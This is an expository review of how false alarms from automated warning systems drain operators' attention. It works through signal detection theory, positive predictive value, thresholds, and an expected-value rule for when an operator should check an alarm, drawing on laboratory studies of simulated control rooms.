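# How False Alarms Use Up Operators' Attention, and What Roles People Can Realistically Hold alongside Automation

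## How alarms work and why most of them are false

An alarm system is automation that watches a process or place, sorts what it finds into normal and critical, and signals the critical cases to a person, the operator. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars, bedside monitors in hospitals and on-screen alerts in chemical plants. The operator decides how to respond to each signal and usually answers for the outcome. In nearly all work where safety depends on alarms, many of them are false, meaning they go off when nothing is wrong. Someone has to deal with each one, which takes time and attention from the operator's other work, even if a false alarm seems minor compared with an undetected fire. The number of false alarms and their causes therefore matter when deciding which jobs people can do alongside automation.

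Operators usually have other work to do while an automated system watches for problems. A pilot flies the aircraft while an alerting system checks for other traffic, and a nurse looks after one patient while monitors track several more. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), an early mathematical analysis of such arrangements, calls the operator's role that of an "alerted-monitor" and identifies it in automated factories, on flight decks and in power plant control rooms. The automated system monitors the process all the time. The operator turns to the process when the alarm sounds, and may then look at the data, confirm or overrule the automated judgement, and act.

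At that moment the operator can respond in three ways, according to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). The operator can comply, which means immediately doing whatever a real critical event would require, ignore the alarm and carry on, or check other information before deciding. Checking requires what the literature calls alarm validity information, such as a raw reading, a camera image or what the operator sees after walking to the machine. A pilot who gets an in-flight icing alert often has no such information and has to act on a guess about whether the alarm is true. Where the information exists, getting it takes time, so even an operator who could verify every alarm has a reason to verify only some.

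### Four outcomes and a threshold

The usual way to describe an alarm system is with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how any detector, human or mechanical, tells signals from noise. The situation is either critical or normal, and the system either sounds or stays silent, which gives four outcomes. During a critical event, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. In a normal situation, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Two proportions sum up the system's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of critical events that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of normal situations that do.

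*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how operators adapt to unreliable aids, gives an example with 100 situations, 40 of them critical. The system signals 32 of the 40 critical situations, so H is 0.8, and 24 of the 60 normal ones, so F is 0.4. F is the share of normal situations that set off an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. In this example, 24 of the 56 alarms are false, or 43%, which is close to F, but the two can differ widely with other numbers.

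Both rates come from a single measurement. Suppose the system computes a number for each situation, such as a temperature or a score for how likely two aircraft are to collide, and sounds when the number passes a threshold. Sensors are noisy and processes vary, so normal situations sometimes produce high numbers and critical ones low numbers. On a graph the readings form two overlapping bell curves, one for normal situations and another, further to the right, for critical ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the system's sensitivity, d′. The part of the critical curve that lies to the right of the threshold is the hit rate, and the part of the normal curve that lies to the right of it is the false alarm rate. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, give the formulas:

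d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The threshold's position is given by c, which is zero midway between the peaks, negative for a system that tends to sound and positive for one that tends to stay silent. With H = 0.8 and F = 0.4, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations below the critical peak and 0.25 above the normal peak, so d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29.

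A designer can easily raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more real events. Reducing both kinds of error requires higher sensitivity, which comes from better sensors, data or algorithms, and these can only help so much when the warning has to come early. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe) discusses a traffic display meant to warn pilots of conflicts well in advance. The further ahead the system projects, the less certain the aircraft's paths become, so sensitivity drops. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis by Jones, describes the same tradeoff in cars. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard went away by itself.

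### The arithmetic of rare events

Operators do not see an alarm system's H or F, but experience can give them a fair idea of two other quantities, as Manzey and colleagues point out. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of alarms that are true. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the share of silent periods, or of all-clear signals, that are correct. Both depend on the system and on the base rate p, which is the share of monitored situations that are critical.

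The dependence is simple to derive. Out of N situations, pN are critical, and the system signals a share H of these, which makes pHN true alarms. The other (1 − p)N situations are normal, and the system signals a share F of them, which makes (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Counting the silent periods in the same way gives NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)).

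Suppose a very good system has H = 0.99 and F = 0.01, and one situation in 1,000 is critical. The system's sensitivity is about 4.65, on a scale where Schuler treats 5 as near perfect. Among 100,000 situations, 100 are critical, and the system catches 99 of them. Of the 99,900 normal situations, 1%, or 999, also set off the alarm. The operator therefore receives 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are true. PPV is 0.09, so about 91% of the alarms are false, even though the system classifies 99% of situations correctly.

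*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument about cars when cheap, reliable radar was making collision warnings practical. It showed that because collisions are so rare, the probability of a collision after an alarm is quite low even when the system has a high hit rate and few false alarms. The ratio of true to false alarms equals p/(1 − p), the odds of a critical event before any alarm, multiplied by H/F, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and H/F is 99, so there is about one true alarm for every ten false ones. For half the alarms to be true, H/F would have to reach 999. Since H cannot exceed 1, nearly all of that improvement would have to come from cutting F to about one false alarm in 1,000 normal situations.

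The size of p depends partly on what counts as one situation, and for a system that monitors continuously, that choice is somewhat arbitrary. A sensor that takes a reading every second takes 86,400 a day. If one normal reading in 10,000 crosses the threshold by chance, the operator gets eight or nine false alarms a day from that sensor, even though an F of 0.0001 would normally count as good. PPV avoids this problem because anyone can count the alarms and check afterwards which were true, without first deciding how many correct rejections to count in a quiet night.

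Many real systems are much less sensitive than the one in this example. A detector with H = 0.8 and F = 0.4, values that Manzey and colleagues also used for the alarm system in their experiments, is mediocre and biased towards sounding the alarm. The table shows its results per 1,000 situations, first at Schuler's base rate of 0.4 and then at 0.05. It then shows two attempts to improve the results by raising the threshold while the sensitivity stays at 1.09.

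| Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 320 | 240 | 80 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 40 | 380 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 25 | 130 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

The device is the same in the first two rows, but critical events are rarer in the second, so PPV falls from 0.57 to about 0.10. Raising the threshold does little to restore it. If the designer accepts a hit rate of 0.5, the threshold sits at the peak of the critical distribution, 1.09 standard deviations above the normal peak, and F drops to about 0.14. The system then misses half of all critical events, and 84% of its alarms are still false. Even if it missed four in five, about 71% of its alarms would be false. Raising the threshold does reduce the number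 of alarms, from 420 to 155 and then to 35, which is a relief to the people who answer them. But an operator who already doubted the alarms would still have little reason to believe them.

A high threshold helps more when the sensitivity is high. For the very good system, cutting the hit rate from 0.99 to 0.90 would lower F to about 0.0004 if the data follow normal curves. Among 100,000 situations, that would leave 90 true alarms and about 37 false ones, a PPV of 0.7. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the far tail of the normal curve, where real sensor data are least likely to follow it. Still, it suggests that advice about thresholds has to start from the sensitivity of the particular system.

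An alarm with a low PPV can still be useful. In the first example, an alarm raises the chance of a critical event from 1 in 1,000 to about 90 in 1,000, and anyone who can look should probably do so. With H = 0.8, F = 0.4 and p = 0.05, it raises the chance from 5% to just under 10%, which is much weaker evidence. The high NPVs in the table are less impressive than they look. Where only 5% of situations are critical, a person with no alarm system who always assumed that all was well would be right 95% of the time, compared with 98% for someone who assumed so when the system was silent.

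The base rate also complicates the laboratory evidence. Schuler notes that critical events are rare in the world but that experimenters make them frequent, because a session would otherwise contain hardly any. For example, Wiczorek and Meyer gave some participants in a simulated quality-control task a high-sensitivity system with a d′ of 2.6. Half of the products were faulty, and 90% of the alarms were true. If one product in 100 had been faulty, about 8% of the same system's alarms would have been true.

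### Compliance and reliance

Operators respond to a warning system's silence as well as to its alarms. Compliance means acting on an alarm as if it were true, and reliance means taking no action or precaution while the system is silent. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students judged visual signals in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The results suggested that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions. Meyer developed the distinction between compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), and the field has used it since.

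Operators who reason perfectly should base their compliance only on how often alarms are true (PPV) and their reliance only on how often silence is correct (NPV). A low threshold produces many false alarms and few misses, so these operators should comply less and rely more, and they should be able to give their full attention to other tasks while the system is silent.

Compliance and reliance are not fully independent in practice. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with a red or green cue before each image. The researchers varied NPV between 0.75 and 0.95 for some groups while holding PPV at 0.90, and varied PPV for others while holding NPV at 0.90. They measured compliance and reliance as shifts in each student's threshold c relative to blocks without cues. NPV made no difference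 to compliance, as the theory predicts, but PPV did affect reliance. When a quarter of the red cues were false, the students stopped using the green ones altogether, although 90% of the green cues were correct.

Earlier work had found the same asymmetry. In the experiments in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), as Wiczorek and colleagues summarize them, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. One proposed explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily. Wiczorek and colleagues made both errors equally visible, with feedback after every image, and still found the effect, which counts against the simple version of that idea. They suggest instead that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, and so stop relying on silence as soon as their trust drops for any reason.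 The groups were small, about 15 students each, and other studies have found the two responses more independent. If the asymmetry is real, though, a low threshold gives the operator less freedom than the arithmetic implies, because the false alarms make it harder to trust the silence even when that trust is warranted.

### Why designers set thresholds low

Designers nevertheless set thresholds low nearly everywhere. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach. The system signals the slightest deviation from the normal state so that it misses as few critical events as possible. Designers choose this because a miss can mean a collision or a death, while a false alarm seems to take up only a few seconds. In the table, raising the hit rate from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 15 misses per 1,000 situations and adds 250 false alarms, or about 17 for each miss prevented. The low threshold is therefore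 the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 17 times as bad as a false alarm, a condition easily met in aviation or intensive care.

Liability also gives manufacturers a reason to accept more false alarms. Bach and colleagues (2018), writing about hospital alarms, quote the observation that a manufacturer is much more likely to be held liable for an alarm that failed to sound than for problems caused by false alarms. Clinicians who adjust the settings themselves also tend to be cautious, and the usual limits suit a general population better than the individual patient. The people who choose the threshold therefore bear much of the blame for missed events, while other people have to respond to the false alarms.

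This reasoning underestimates the burden of false alarms. One takes only a few seconds to deal with, but 380 among every 420 alarms take up a working day. The operator may also learn to respond slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect, and some of the hits gained from the low threshold would then be wasted. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm system and the human mathematically as two detectors that watch partly overlapping, noisy evidence, and asked which threshold makes the pair perform best. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm system the best detection and false alarm rates on its own, and Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the pair. Performance depended heavily on how the human's way of monitoring interacted with the threshold, and they expected large gains from choosing the threshold with the operator's workload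 in mind.

In one experiment, however, a lower threshold helped. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while an imperfect alert warned them of traffic conflicts on a display. With the neutral threshold, the system made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events. With the low one, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less readily with the second system, but they judged conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor better on target. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some increase in false alarms is justified because misses can have serious consequences. But more than half of the 80 events were real conflicts, so lowering the threshold only reduced PPV from 0.78 to 0.72. Since about seven in ten alarms were still true, we can't learn much from the experiment about operators for whom nine in ten are false. Wickens and Colcombe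 mention that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the conflict alerts may be false.

### Better operators receive worse warnings

Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*, argued that in many jobs the base rate depends partly on what the operator does. For example, a skilled operator who notices a tank warming up opens a valve, which prevents the critical event that would have set off a true alarm. This doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, because nothing in the process caused them. With fewer true alarms and just as many false ones, the PPV falls even though the device hasn't changed.

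With H = 0.8 and F = 0.4, the formula gives a PPV of about 0.10 for an operator who lets 5% of situations become critical. A colleague who prevents half of those events works at a base rate of 0.025 and has a PPV of about 0.05. When critical events are already rare, halving them comes close to halving the PPV. Meyer and Bitan showed this effect both in theory and in an experiment with a process control task. The size of the drop depends on the assumption that skill doesn't change the false alarm rate. An operator who holds the temperature steadier might also keep normal readings further from the threshold and so prevent some false alarms, which would make the drop smaller. The drop would disappear only if false alarms fell in the same proportion as true ones.

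An alarm system is therefore hard to judge by its record. A manufacturer can state H and F but not the PPV, which depends on the crew using the system. If nearly every alarm in a control room is false, the alarm system may be bad, the operators may be very good, or both. Training that helps operators catch problems early will tend to make their alarms less believable and give them less practice with true ones.

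Air traffic controllers also watch their sector continuously alongside the alerting system, and the four outcomes do not capture their decisions well. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) examined cases in which controllers acted on their own judgement, independently of the alert, and cases in which they responded to an alert but waited for more information before acting. It describes traditional signal detection theory as an incomplete account of such decisions. An alert about a conflict that the controller has already begun to resolve can count as a hit but give the controller no new information. A controller who waits for more information has neither complied with the alert nor ignored it.

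## When an alarm is worth checking

An air traffic controller who waits for more information before acting on an alert makes two decisions about it. Manzey and colleagues credit this idea to Allendoerfer and colleagues and build on it in a two-stage account of how people respond to alarms. The operator first judges from experience how likely an alarm of that kind is to be true. If it seems likely enough, the operator complies at once, and if it seems unlikely enough, the operator ignores it. Otherwise, the operator moves to the more laborious second stage and checks the raw reading or the camera image before deciding what to do. The account does not specify these thresholds, which depend on how much effort a check takes and what it could prevent.

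### The expected value of a check

Jessie Yang proposed a rule for this choice in a 2024 working paper, and Schuler sets out the derivation. It needs five quantities, all in the same unit, such as money or points:

- Vhit is the value of responding to a true alarm.
- Vcr is the value of leaving a false alarm alone (a correct rejection).
- Cfa is the cost of responding to a false alarm, for example by stopping a machine that was running well.
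- Cmiss is the cost of leaving a true alarm unanswered. The miss here is the operator's, since the alarm system has done its job.
- C is the cost of a check, which is mostly time and attention taken from other tasks.

The expected value of a response is its average result over many alarms, of which a share PPV are true and the rest false:

Comply: PPV × Vhit − (1 − PPV) × Cfa

Ignore: (1 − PPV) × Vcr − PPV × Cmiss

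Check: PPV × Vhit + (1 − PPV) × Vcr − C

The last line applies when a check always reveals whether an alarm is true. The operator then responds to every true alarm and no false ones, and incurs C for each check.

Checking and complying lead to the same action when the alarm is true, so a check can only improve on compliance when the alarm is false. Subtracting the first line from the third gives an advantage of (1 − PPV) × (Vcr + Cfa) − C. In the same way, a check can only improve on ignoring the alarm when the alarm is true, and its advantage there is PPV × (Vhit + Cmiss) − C. Checking is the best response when both differences are positive, which means that

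C / (Vhit + Cmiss) < PPV < 1 − C / (Vcr + Cfa)

The four values affect the decision only through two sums. Vhit + Cmiss is how much better it is to respond than to hold back when the alarm is true, and Vcr + Cfa is how much better it is to hold back than to respond when the alarm is false.

Doctors have had the same rule for decades, although Schuler calls this strategy novel and it may be new to research on alarms. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked in 1980 when a patient's probability of disease justifies a diagnostic test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below a lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above an upper one. If the test is perfect, Böttcher and Felder's formulas for the two thresholds reduce to Yang's. The reasoning in *Should Malaria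 Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* also applies to alarms. A test uses resources, so it makes sense only if its result could change the decision.

### Three cases

Suppose all four outcomes have stakes of the same size, V, and checking carries a penalty of 0.5V. The lower bound is then 0.5V/2V, or 0.25, and the upper bound is 0.75. The operator should ignore alarms that are true less than a quarter of the time, comply with those that are true more than three quarters of the time, and check the rest.

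Equal stakes are unusual in safety work. If ignoring a true alarm loses 20V, the lower bound drops to 0.5V/21V, or about 0.02, while the upper bound stays at 0.75. Checking is then clearly the best policy even when 90% of alarms are false. At a base rate of 0.05, the mediocre detector described earlier gave 380 false alarms out of 420. An operator who checks all 420 has a net gain of 210V, whereas complying with all of them would lose 340V and ignoring all of them would lose 420V. An observer who saw 380 checks find nothing might conclude that the operator was too anxious or did not understand the system, but every check was worth making at these stakes.

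In the third case, the loss from checking (C) is large. As C rises, the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls until they meet, and beyond that point no alarm is worth checking. With equal stakes, they meet when C reaches V. The bounds had crossed in Schuler's experiment, where a correct response earned 5 points, an error lost none and a check took away 3.97 points on average. The lower bound was 0.79 and the upper bound was 0.21, so participants would have done best never to check.

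The table gives the expected value of each response per alarm, in units of V. Vhit, Vcr and Cfa all equal V throughout.

| Cmiss | C | PPV | Comply | Ignore | Check | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Ignore |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Check |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.50 | Comply |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.58 | 0.50 | Ignore |
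| 20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −1.10 | 0.50 | Check |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | Comply or ignore |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −1.10 | −0.20 | Check |

The last two rows have the same demanding check. It isn't worth making when the stakes are equal, even for an alarm that is as likely to be true as false, but it is the best of three poor options when a miss loses 20V.

Schuler's text departs from the derivation at one point. It recommends that between the two bounds the operator should comply with a share of alarms equal to the PPV and check the others, but the inequalities imply that the operator should check every alarm in that range. With equal stakes, C at 0.5V and a PPV of 0.6, checking every alarm is worth 0.50V per alarm, while complying blindly with 60% of them and checking the other 40% is worth only 0.32V. The slip may have arisen because an operator who checks every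 alarm and acts on the result will also respond to a share equal to the PPV, since that is the share of alarms that are true.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where they are least certain whether an alarm is true. That is the right place only if the stakes are equal. Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most at the probability where the doctor would otherwise be indifferent between treating and not treating. For alarms, this is the PPV at which complying and ignoring have the same expected value:

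PPV = (Vcr + Cfa) / (Vhit + Cmiss + Vcr + Cfa)

Checking is most useful when the probability that an alarm is true is 0.5 with equal stakes, or 2/23 (about 0.09) when a miss loses 20V. In the second case, the alarms most worth checking are false about nine times in ten. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) calculates how much it is worth paying to verify a model before using it in safety-critical work. It similarly concludes that verification should go where it most helps the decision, which is not necessarily where uncertainty is greatest.

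### Checks that can be wrong or slow

Real checks are fallible because a camera may not show the leak or a tired operator may overlook it. Suppose a check correctly identifies 90% of true alarms and 90% of false ones. With equal stakes and C at 0.5V, the range for checking under Böttcher and Felder's formulas narrows from 0.25–0.75 to 0.35–0.65. When the penalty for a miss is 20V, the lower bound rises only from 0.02 to 0.04, but the upper bound falls from 0.75 to 0.33. Above 0.33, the operator should respond without checking, because a check would wrongly dismiss one real emergency in ten.

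Medical decisions show a similar pattern. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Boyles and colleagues asked participants whether they would test, treat or do neither for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The researchers used the answers and the accuracy of a common rapid test to calculate the range of probabilities of tuberculosis at which testing made sense. For an inpatient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the range was 8.2% to 97% if the patient was stable and 0.08% to 23% if the patient was unstable. Both testing and treating without a test were therefore justified at lower probabilities for unstable patients.

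These formulas also assume that the errors of the alarm and the check are independent given the true state. Böttcher and Felder make this assumption about successive medical tests and note that results may be correlated in practice. An operator who checks a temperature alarm by reading the display of the same faulty sensor will see the alarm confirmed but learn almost nothing. Reading a second sensor or walking to the tank is a much better check, even if it takes longer.

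Checking also delays the response to a true alarm. If this delay reduces the payoff by D, the lower bound becomes C/(Vhit + Cmiss − D) and the upper bound becomes (Vcr + Cfa − C)/(Vcr + Cfa + D). With equal stakes and C at 0.5V, the range closes when D reaches V. If Cmiss rises to 20V and D is 5V, the range is about 0.03 to 0.21, so the operator should check an alarm with a PPV of 0.10 but act at once on one with a PPV of 0.30.

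### What the operator knows about the alarm

The PPV is an average, and alarms often come in related groups. A loose sensor may set off the same false alarm twenty times in an hour. After the operator has checked the first few, the probability that the next one is true is far below the system's overall PPV and may well be below the lower bound. The rule still works if the operator applies it to the probability that this particular alarm is true, given what has happened so far. An operator following the rule can therefore check nearly every new alarm and still ignore the twentieth repeat.

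Operators also have to estimate the PPV from experience, and they have little experience of rare events. With a PPV of 0.10, 20 alarms in a row will all be false about one time in eight. An operator who sees such a run may decide that the system is useless, even though, when a miss means a loss of 20V, that PPV is well above the level at which ignoring alarms makes sense. An operator who then stops checking may never discover the mistake, because ignoring an alarm often means never learning whether it was true. Early checks are therefore worth more than the rule implies, since each one also improves the estimate of the PPV.

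*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment of a similar problem, in which people have cheap but imperfect AI judgements and can pay for a human to verify some of them. When the AI's error rates are unknown, people estimate them from a pilot set of items that both the AI and a human have judged. The policy for choosing what to verify stays close to optimal as long as the pilot is accurate enough. Few operators get such a pilot, so they learn on the job from whichever alarms they happened to check.

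People can also disagree about the values of the outcomes. De Rooij and colleagues report that expected-utility calculations put the threshold for treating one common form of tuberculosis at a probability of about 2–3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. Physicians may consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Similarly, an operator who dreads shutting down a plant for nothing has a high Cfa in Yang's terms, which raises the upper bound and makes it rational to check alarms that a colleague would simply obey.

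### When the cost of a check is unknown

The assumption that C is fixed is the hardest to defend. When a nurse looks at a screen for ten seconds, C is very small on a quiet night and large while another patient is deteriorating. An operator who knows the current value of C should check whenever it is below the most that a perfect check can be worth, which is the smaller of PPV × (Vhit + Cmiss) and (1 − PPV) × (Vcr + Cfa). With equal stakes and a PPV of 0.30, this limit is 0.6V. An operator may therefore sensibly check one alarm and ignore an identical one an hour later, if C has risen above the limit in the meantime.

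But the operator often can't know the loss from a check (C), because it depends on what happens elsewhere while they are looking at the alarm. The best they can do is use the average loss over all the situations that look the same to them, and experience is a poor guide to that average if rare events account for most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 checks in 100 lose 0.1V each, and the hundredth makes the operator overlook an unannounced event, which loses 50V. The average loss is about 0.6V, six times what a check usually seems to lose. With equal stakes and a PPV of 0.10, an operator who believes that C is 0.1V will check every alarm and expect to gain 0.9V each time. They will actually gain an average of 0.4V, whereas ignoring the alarms would have gained them 0.8V. They may never discover the error, since nobody may connect the overlooked event with a check that was under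 way at the time.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. If leaving a true alarm unanswered costs 20V, checking remains the best response at a PPV of 0.10 until the average cost of a check reaches 1.8V. In the example, the overlooked event would have to cost about 170V to change the decision. Frequent checking can therefore be rational even when it sometimes leads to serious oversights, but those oversights have to be measured to know whether it is. Even the designers of an experiment can misjudge the cost of checking. Schuler reports that checks cost more than expected in a simple computer task where everything was scored.

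C also depends on the number of alarms. The rule treats each alarm separately, as if C were the same for the fiftieth check of the hour as for the first. If a check takes a minute and alarms arrive every minute, an operator who follows the rule for each alarm will do nothing else. C must then include the value of everything the operator has stopped doing, such as checking other alarms. It will rise with each further check until some alarms are no longer worth checking.

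### When no check is possible

When operators have no information to check whether an alarm is true, they can only respond to it or ignore it. In experiments by Bliss and colleagues (1995), summarized by Manzey and colleagues, most participants responded to a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true (the PPV), which is called probability matching. Only about 10% of participants responded to every alarm when the PPV was 0.75 or to none when it was 0.25.

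Matching is a mistake if the alarms are indistinguishable. An operator who responds to a randomly chosen share q of them gets an average of q times the value of complying plus (1 − q) times the value of ignoring. If complying is worth more than ignoring, every ignored alarm lowers this average, and if ignoring is worth more, every response lowers it, so the best policy is always to answer every alarm or none. The operator should switch from ignoring all alarms to answering all of them at the indifference point given above, which is a PPV of 0.5 with equal stakes and about 0.09 when a miss loses 20V.

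*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. If one of two options succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, always choosing the better one succeeds 70% of the time. Someone who matches, choosing each option as often as it succeeds, is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The loss from matching can be larger with alarms. Out of 1,000 alarms with a PPV of 0.10, a person who matches answers 100 at random, of which about 10 are true, and leaves about 90 real emergencies unanswered. If each missed emergency means a loss of 20V, the average result is −1.07V per alarm, which is only slightly better than ignoring every alarm (−1.10V) and clearly worse than answering every alarm (−0.80V).

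*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyzes an industrial case in which a sensor alerts a control room operator that a milk container is empty, so that cleaning can start. Under the assumed costs and probabilities, the operator does best to start cleaning at every alert, even when they suspect it is false, because their suspicion is too weak as evidence to change the best action.

People may match because they are looking for a pattern. Saldana and colleagues found that people chose the best option more consistently with three options than with two, which fits this explanation because patterns are harder to search for among three. People may also match because they suspect the odds will change. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* points out that always choosing the likelier option is best only if the probabilities are fixed and the trials are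 independent. If responding reveals whether an alarm was true, an operator who normally ignores it might reasonably answer it now and then to find out whether a repair has improved it, but this is not a reason to answer a share of alarms equal to the PPV.

A mixed record also doesn't prove that someone is matching. A pilot may heed an icing alert in freezing cloud and disregard it in warm, dry air, where it is much less likely to be true. Over a year, the pilot will have answered some alerts and ignored others, but may have responded the same way every time in each condition.

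## What people do when they can check an alarm

Early laboratory work mostly studied people who could not check an alarm, and often found a cry-wolf effect. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), as summarized by Manzey and colleagues, most people responded quickly to warnings when at least 39% of them were true, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues observed probability matching, in which people likewise left more alarms unanswered as the PPV fell. Many operators can look at a gauge or a camera image before they decide, but few researchers had studied how people use such information when most alarms are false. Manzey and colleagues did so in four experiments with 256 students.

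### A simulated chemical plant

The students played control room operators in a chemical plant. A container of finished product reached an inspection point every eight to ten seconds, and an alarm system showed a green light if it classified the product as sound or a red light if faulty. To comply with a red light, the student clicked a button that sent the container back for rework. If the student did nothing, the container passed. The students also had to order chemicals. The screen showed how much of a chemical the plant needed and how much it had, and the student had 15 seconds to work out the difference, type it in and send the order.

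The alarm system always had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81%, which gave different groups a PPV of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a correct order earned 1.5. The points determined a cash bonus that could more than double the basic payment of €7. Since a miss and a false alarm lost the same number of points, ignoring an alarm at a PPV of 0.1 was as good a choice as complying with one at 0.9, and each was right nine times in ten.

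Each student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every mistake. They then saw a table of the system's true hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so they knew how good their alarms were. The scored blocks also had 100 containers each, but students got no feedback on individual decisions. The table in this section shows how the four experiments differed and what people most often did at the two extremes.

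| Students | Time for a check | Other tasks | Usual response at PPV 0.1 | Usual response at PPV 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | Orders | Ignore | Comply |
| 80 | About 8 seconds | Orders | Check | Comply |
| 60 | About 14 seconds | Orders | Check | Comply |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | Orders and coolant | Ignore | Comply |

Students who couldn't check the alarms differed in how they responded. In the three groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms in the second block, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. In the two groups with higher PPVs, 16 of 21 answered nearly all. The group averages rose with the PPV almost as if everyone had been matching probabilities, which hid these differences. The students who answered only some alarms tended to answer too many. At a PPV of 0.3, they answered 47% on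 average. Ignoring every alarm would have earned them 0.8 points per alarm, compared with about 0.05 for answering 47% at random.

This kind of cry-wolf effect need not come from distrust. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed data from what appear to be the same 56 students. Students who believed the PPV was higher answered more alarms (a correlation of 0.65), and their trust ratings did not explain this link. Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at 0.1, perhaps because students at 0.1 could predict that an alarm would be false. Ignoring alarms also left more time for orders, and the groups with low PPVs sent more orders. Many of these students seem to have decided, sensibly, that answering the alarms wasn't worth their time.

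### Adding an eight-second check

For the next 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a way to check a container. The student clicked a button, picked the container from a list and waited two seconds for a coloured image of the heat inside it. The image was always accurate. Each check took about 8 seconds, during which the student could not work on orders.

Students in the groups with PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3 now checked almost every alarm, although most checks only confirmed that the alarm was false. Nobody in these groups ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and only two people ignored more than half of them in the second block. Across all the groups, students ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, so repeated false alarms did not make them less willing to check, at least over two blocks of about 13 minutes each. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to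 0.7, and its frequency did not differ reliably over that range. At 0.9, students checked less often, and the most common response was to comply without checking.

The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished when students could check the alarms. The researchers had expected checking to peak at a PPV of 0.5, and students at a PPV of 0.1 to ignore most alarms, as those without a check had done. A review by Bliss (2003), which Manzey and colleagues cite, reports a similar pattern for more reliable alarms, with PPVs between 0.5 and 0.75. No more than 12% of people treated all alarms alike when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

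Because people checked so much, they made better decisions with less reliable alarms. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, but on only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. At 0.9, they would have done slightly better by complying with every alarm, which would have been right 90% of the time.

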